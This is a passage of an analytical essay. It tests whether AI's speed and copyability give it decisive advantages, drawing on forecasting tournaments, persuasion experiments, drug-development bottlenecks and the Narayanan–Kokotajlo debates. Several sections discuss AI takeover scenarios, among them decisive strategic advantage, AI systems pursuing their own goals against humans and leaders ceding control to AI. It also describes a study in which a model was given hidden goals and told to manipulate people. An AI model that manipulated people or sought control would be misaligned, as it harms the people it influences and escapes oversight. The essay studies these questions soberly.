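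If the critique is right, human limits other than speed matter a great deal, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. But the successes would then be due to the quality of the AI's thinking, which is not part of the argument from speed and number. If the AI instead found the proofs by trying more approaches than mathematicians had time for, the successes support that argument directly. A proof checker can't help decide between these explanations, because it accepts a correct proof however the AI found it. Mathematicians had 167 years to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that a modest amount of extra time would not have been enough.

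### Where speed pays and success is easy to check

Two questions are more useful than asking whether a task is narrow:

| Task | Does speed pay? | Can somebody check success? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down an overheating reactor | Yes, in reaction time | Yes, within seconds |
| Playing chess | Yes, in calculation | Yes, at the end of the game |
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, in thinking time | Yes, by computer if the proof is formal |
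| Finding a flaw in a program | Yes, in thinking time and number of attempts | Yes, if the program crashes |
| Forecasting an election | Somewhat, through more reading and more forecasts | Yes, but only afterwards and over many questions |
| Changing a stranger's mind in a text chat | Yes, in writing speed | Partly, with a survey |
| Choosing what a laboratory should study | Somewhat | Hardly, and only after years |

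Machines have done best on tasks like the first four. The reply applies much better to choosing what to study, where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

People can also make a task easier to check by specifying it better, though this takes work. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not report how many attempts writing it took, and released neither the prompt nor the code. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work alone on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods.

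It is therefore more convincing to claim that speed matters only in well-specified domains than that it matters only in narrow ones. How much work remains where speed gives AI little advantage depends on how fast people, or AI itself, can turn vague goals into tests.

### How much room chance leaves

Nobody can reliably predict a coin toss, however long they think about it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "irreducible error" for the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance.

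The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and only (q − p)² depends on the forecaster's skill. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning (p) and a forecaster says 60% (q). The expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would get 0.21, which is less than 5% better, so even a superhuman mind would have little advantage at this task.

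But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70% is an average over two equally common kinds of race that look alike in national polls. The candidate wins 90% of one kind and 50% of the other, and a forecaster who reads the local news can tell them apart. For that forecaster, the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Faster reading may therefore reduce error that looked irreducible, as long as the useful information is available somewhere.

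The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It points out that there is no single human level, since the best forecasters are far better than average, and that the best keep improving. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure forecasting skill, and he eventually identified "superforecasters", who predict far better than most people. Around 2015 the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 might have thought professional pundits had already reached it. There is also no reason to think evolution made people as good at forecasting as possible.

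The project does concede that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasting is more plausibly near its limit than, say, energy generation.

Their essay answers the objection fairly well. They claim that people are near the limit, not at it, and they compare AI with trained teams that use simple automated tools. Superforecaster teams and better averaging have improved human forecasts, and they expect such improvements to continue. They also admit that their prediction needs to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

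This answer works only while people add something to their tools. If an AI forecaster became more accurate alone than with a person's help, forecasting would be like chess after 2013, even if the AI's lead was small.

Some evidence suggests that the room for improvement in forecasting is small. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that it is possible to forecast better than the best humans.

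### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It combines each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions, on subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that both did equally well:

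| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals' lead in both 2026 tournaments was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

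The bots have not outperformed the trained team, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But the bots closed a large gap in about a year. If their scores now stay near zero, that will be evidence for a limit close to the human level, but if they keep rising, the limit must be higher. The change from spring to summer was too small to show which is happening.

Adding more bots did not help. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08. This suggests that having more bots isn't enough to produce good forecasts, but it doesn't test copying, because the extra bots were weaker than the top ten.

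Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The leading entrants in that contest compete as individuals, so the win doesn't show that AI beats a trained team. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks they are close to human performance, though he didn't think so a year earlier.

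In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI systems with human performance at a single point in time.

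ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets, and it gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants had done worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. The markets may already be nearly as accurate as chance allows, but a price also combines the work of many traders, which is hard for any single forecaster to improve on.

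Even if AI never becomes more accurate than a trained team, it is much faster and cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that hiring superforecasters to work on a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The argument from speed and number requires only that AI match the team's accuracy, so it could still hold if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error. A government with cheap and accurate forecasts could compare hundreds of versions of a policy before choosing one.

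A government deciding whether to raise a particular tax would need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if it does. Alexander lists these among the open problems. They are also harder to check, because a government that does not raise the tax never finds out what would have happened if it had.

### Persuasion

A study of persuasion has produced an unexpected result given Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

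Much of the AI's advantage came from throughput. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take more than eight and a half minutes of a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. Its lead over debaters who had received further coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it doesn't separate their effects, but Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of claims matters most, whether or not the claims are accurate. Few people would have expected superhuman speed to help in political conversation, so this is direct evidence against step 2.

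However, the debaters were not using the best available tools. The platform blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, so they could not even paste answers they had prepared themselves. A campaigner with a good library of prepared replies, or with an AI that drafts them, might close much of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that AI beats people who have to type every message, but this may not hold for people who use AI.

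It also doesn't test the prediction itself, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. Donating did cost participants money, but very little, and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up £20.

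The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A change of opinion also does not reliably predict what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

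*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the kind of influence Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health, and in some conversations told it to use manipulative techniques. The model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour, but the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a human manipulator. Akbulut and colleagues also explain that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. This rules out a proper test of the prediction, such as an experiment that persuades people to give up their savings.

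Fraud may eventually provide evidence that speed matters outside narrow, well-specified domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminals who use AI-generated content to get people to send them money. Human swindlers do this too, so such cases don't show that AI is more persuasive, and Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that it isn't. But an AI that is only as persuasive as a human can still cause more harm by reaching more people. If one target in a thousand pays, a swindler who manages ten conversations a day succeeds about once every hundred days, while an equally persuasive AI that holds 10,000 conversations a day succeeds about ten times a day.

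## When being faster decides the outcome

According to the argument from speed and number, AI would outpace people decisively. A lead is decisive if it lets the leader secure something the slower side can't get later. If two laboratories race to patent the same battery, the one that files a day late may lose the patent. But if a translator finishes a manual on Friday instead of Tuesday, the customer only waits three more days.

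A very short lead can be decisive. In the London trading races, the traders who got the shares won by a median of 46 microseconds. By contrast, a city that opens a water plant six months late usually loses only six months of use. Many contests fall between these two cases. The first popular messaging app may keep its users because their friends use it too, but a much better app can still win them over.

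### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's book defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a definition that is easier to test. An actor has the advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own.

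Even if it could think faster, the leader would still have to turn its research into weapons, money or political influence before rivals caught up or stole the results. It would also have to survive its rivals' response. As Pimpale points out, a country under attack might still launch a few nuclear missiles, and the damage could outweigh the gains from even a successful first strike.

A small group would need an enormous gain in productivity. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, Grace's (2014) notes on this part of the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a team with a budget of $1 billion. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. By comparison, Greenblatt and Lifland expected 50 times as many researchers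 working 50 times as fast to make only about 20 times as much algorithmic progress.

Another commenter objected that a team would not need to out-produce the rest of the world if it could steal the world's resources or take over its armies. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he thought a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could give a small group a decisive advantage, because nobody would have time to prepare.

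Some commenters cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others pointed out that disease killed many defenders and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spaniards. An AI might also find human allies, but the Spaniards did not win by thinking faster, so the example is weak evidence about speed.

### Waiting on the outside world

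Suppose a company needs ten years to develop a heart drug. Its staff spend four of those years thinking, which includes designing molecules, planning studies and analysing results. They spend the other six waiting for laboratory experiments (one year), the construction of a factory (one year), trials with patients (three years) and the regulator's decision (one year). If AI does the thinking 50 times faster, the four years shrink to 29 days, and the project takes about 6.1 years.

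| Change | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Thinking runs 50 times faster | 6.1 years |
| Thinking runs a million times faster | 6.0 years |
| Thinking runs 50 times faster, and the company builds the factory during the trials | 5.1 years |

By Amdahl's law, the project would take at least six years even if thinking took no time, so the company gains more by overlapping the steps it has to wait for. Building the factory before it knows whether the drug works saves a year, but the company loses that investment if the drug fails. A trial that measures whether patients live longer over three years takes three years however fast the AI thinks, unless the AI can predict the result well enough to make the trial unnecessary.

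More copies of the AI would let a company with enough money, laboratories and patients develop a hundred drugs at once. The waiting periods would overlap, so the company would produce many more drugs, though the first would arrive no sooner.

Trust also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having recognised the illness first. After such a failure, hospitals have good reason to try the next tool on a few wards before they depend on it.

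Organisations change slowly even when a technology works. Electric power hardly raised factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

In the Bankless podcast episode *AI DEBATE* (2025), Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed how much a very capable AI could shorten these delays. Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligent AI could automate the whole economy in about a year, rather than 20 years. He started from the speed at which American factories switched from cars to planes in the Second World War. He then noted that SpaceX seems to develop rockets about five times faster than older companies such as Boeing, and assumed that superintelligent managers could be another three to five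 times faster.

Narayanan answered that the slowest task in a job becomes its bottleneck, and the slowest sector becomes the economy's. A hospital with one very fast surgeon doesn't treat patients much faster overall. Kokotajlo agreed that bottlenecks matter but thought a capable manager could often work around them.

SpaceX is good evidence that ordinary companies could avoid some of their waiting. But part of its method is to test early and accept failures, which works with uncrewed rockets but would be unacceptable with heart patients. Kokotajlo's further factor of three to five is a guess, because the managers it assumes don't exist yet.

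### Two decades of driving and a few hours of chess

Narayanan's best-known evidence for a limit on speed is the contrast between self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, and AlphaZero, which could safely practise chess against itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reports that AlphaZero surpassed every human player within three hours. Developers can move self-driving cars to harder conditions only after the cars have driven safely in easier ones, so each round of learning takes months or years.

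Real use also reveals problems that developers don't think to simulate. Second Thoughts describes how Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at each other incessantly, annoying the neighbours. A faster mind could have fixed the fault sooner once it knew about it, but the cars had to be put in the same lot before anyone could discover it.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, discusses whether AI could avoid most of this practice. Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested that skills learned in games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. For example, after 10 million practice runs on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer. A firm that could collect 10,000 examples a month would then have enough in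 one month instead of 83 years.

Narayanan agreed that such transfer would be strong evidence against his speed limit. He said the most convincing test would be to develop a real-world ability, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't meet this test, because a computer can check a formal proof without contact with the outside world.

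The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to need less data as its other skills improve, points out that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day. A system that learned more from each conversation could find out a lot about people without running new experiments. This is plausible for knowledge that people reveal when they talk, but conversations wouldn't help much with a new drug, because people can't describe its side effects before they have taken it.

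#### The most aggressive adopters

The project also argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but according to a study the AI Futures Project cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Second Thoughts adds that companies willing to ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might outcompete those that follow them.

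Doctors who ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan still make the decision themselves, so their enthusiasm is good evidence that tools spread quickly but weaker evidence that people will soon let AI act alone. Aggressive adopters can skip only the delays that come from caution. A reckless drug company could sell a drug before the trials ended, but it wouldn't know any sooner whether the drug worked.

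Cotra's version of the point is more worrying. Replacing every worker would take a long time because some professions and regulators are slow, but harmful uses are a likely place for the first explosive effects, since regulation doesn't restrain them in the same way. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fit this pattern, because attackers adopted AI agents without waiting for hospitals to install patches.

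### When each step doubles the effort

Some problems get harder so quickly that even a huge increase in speed hardly helps. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest possible route, and its method needs twice as much calculation for each added stop. If its computer can plan 40 stops in an hour, a computer 1,000 times faster can plan only about 50, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. In general, a speed-up of s adds

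log₂(s)

stops. Even a millionfold speed-up adds only about 20.

Technology writer Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, have used the difficulty of such problems to argue against expecting too much from AI. Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. If most important problems are this hard, the best AI will solve only slightly larger ones than people can, so it will get only slightly greater rewards and the long-term consequences will be small.

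Gwern disputes nearly every step. People rarely need a perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem. Finding the shortest route through many cities can take an enormous amount of computing, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would accept a route that close to the shortest, so it isn't limited to 50 stops.

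Naam also calculated that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get a new one that is 100% as intelligent.

His most important reply for contests is that being slightly better can be enough. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that makes its routes 1–2% more efficient gains a major advantage if its profit margin is only a few percent. Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. The chess program Komodo's 2016 rating implied a score of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

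Even a much smaller advantage adds up over many rounds. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, provided the rounds are independent and the opponent doesn't learn from losing. But this matters only when the parties compete. A charity that improves its delivery routes by 1% saves only 1% of its fuel, because there is no prize for being slightly better than someone else. The complexity argument is therefore a fairly strong objection to the idea that speed makes every hard problem easy, but a weak objection to the idea that speed wins contests.

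### The rival has AI too

In the drug example, a company whose AI thinks 50 times faster finishes almost four years before a rival that works at the old pace, which is probably enough to get the patent. If the rival has the same AI, both finish in about 6.1 years and neither has a lead. Narayanan made this point to Cotra about business in general. A successful company needs an edge over others, so he asked what advantage one copy of an AI that is good at running companies would have over everyone else's copy.

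Cotra replied that people might still lose control. If every company used AI for strategy, human chief executives might have to accept all its decisions to stay competitive, and would be in charge in name only. Narayanan thought the world was heading in that direction and compared it to how companies today can't compete without the internet, but he expected it to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. In this scenario, companies that wait for human judgment would fall behind those that don't, even if no AI had a lead over another.

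A lead over rivals may also shrink when everyone gets faster. Kokotajlo once argued that because a 30-year technological lead has been enough for world domination since the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be enough if progress became ten times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he explained why this was a mistake. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 a year, which puts them three years behind. If AI raises their rate to 1,000 a year, they can reach the leader's present position in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

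The leader can avoid this if it makes most of its own progress and keeps the results secret. Kokotajlo guessed that a company responsible for 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably gain a decisive advantage. Copyability makes secrecy more important, because a rival that steals the weights gets the whole trained system at once.

If AI systems pursued goals of their own, they would be competing with people in general. On the Bankless podcast, Kokotajlo compared this to a million aliens who land on Earth, are slightly better than the best humans at everything and double their population every six months. Narayanan replied that people don't have to give AI systems resources or let groups of them operate unsupervised, and that they can use some systems to guard against others. Kokotajlo expected companies to get governments to allow AI systems these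 resources and this freedom anyway, by warning that China would do so first.

He and his colleagues don't think this outcome is inevitable. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 so the world could prepare.

### A military window that closes

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need separate study. This leaves a large gap in their reply to the claim that speed can be decisive. The AI Futures Project counts the military among the three adopters that matter most, along with governments and AI companies, and notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025.

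The early Cold War is a well-documented case of pressure to decide quickly. Pimpale, citing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, writes that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both sides knew this period would be short, because the Soviet Union had its own programme and information from spies. Some senior American officers therefore argued for a preventive war. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* adds that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947. President Eisenhower rejected a preventive war because of the expected deaths, and the opportunity ended once the Soviet Union could retaliate.

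The side that is behind is also under pressure. According to Astral Codex Ten, a country that expects its enemy to have nuclear weapons next year can either give in or make a desperate attempt to destroy the enemy's programme.

It isn't clear that the American lead was decisive even while it lasted. One commenter in Grace's reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

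AI could make such windows much shorter. If it did four years of weapons research in a month, leaders might have only a few weeks to decide what to do with their lead before a rival repeated the work. They would not deliberate any faster than Eisenhower did, and might be tempted to leave more of the decision to AI. Building and testing the weapons would still take time, which would give both sides longer to think and the side that was behind longer to attack.

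### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three people who co-wrote AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do "just as well but faster and cheaper". The argument from speed and number assumes AI close to this.

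Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI. When AI takes over one task, people move to another, and whatever AI can't yet do delays the rest of the work. Strong AGI would be different because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks. Both camps agree that if companies developed and deployed it within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

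They don't expect this to happen, because they think building strong AGI would require years of feedback from real use and so can't be done in a laboratory. AI 2027 argues that AI companies can build it mainly by automating their own research, and the AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts considerably since the statement. Both sides still want governments to watch for rapid progress inside AI companies, since a secret jump in ability would leave everyone else little time to respond.
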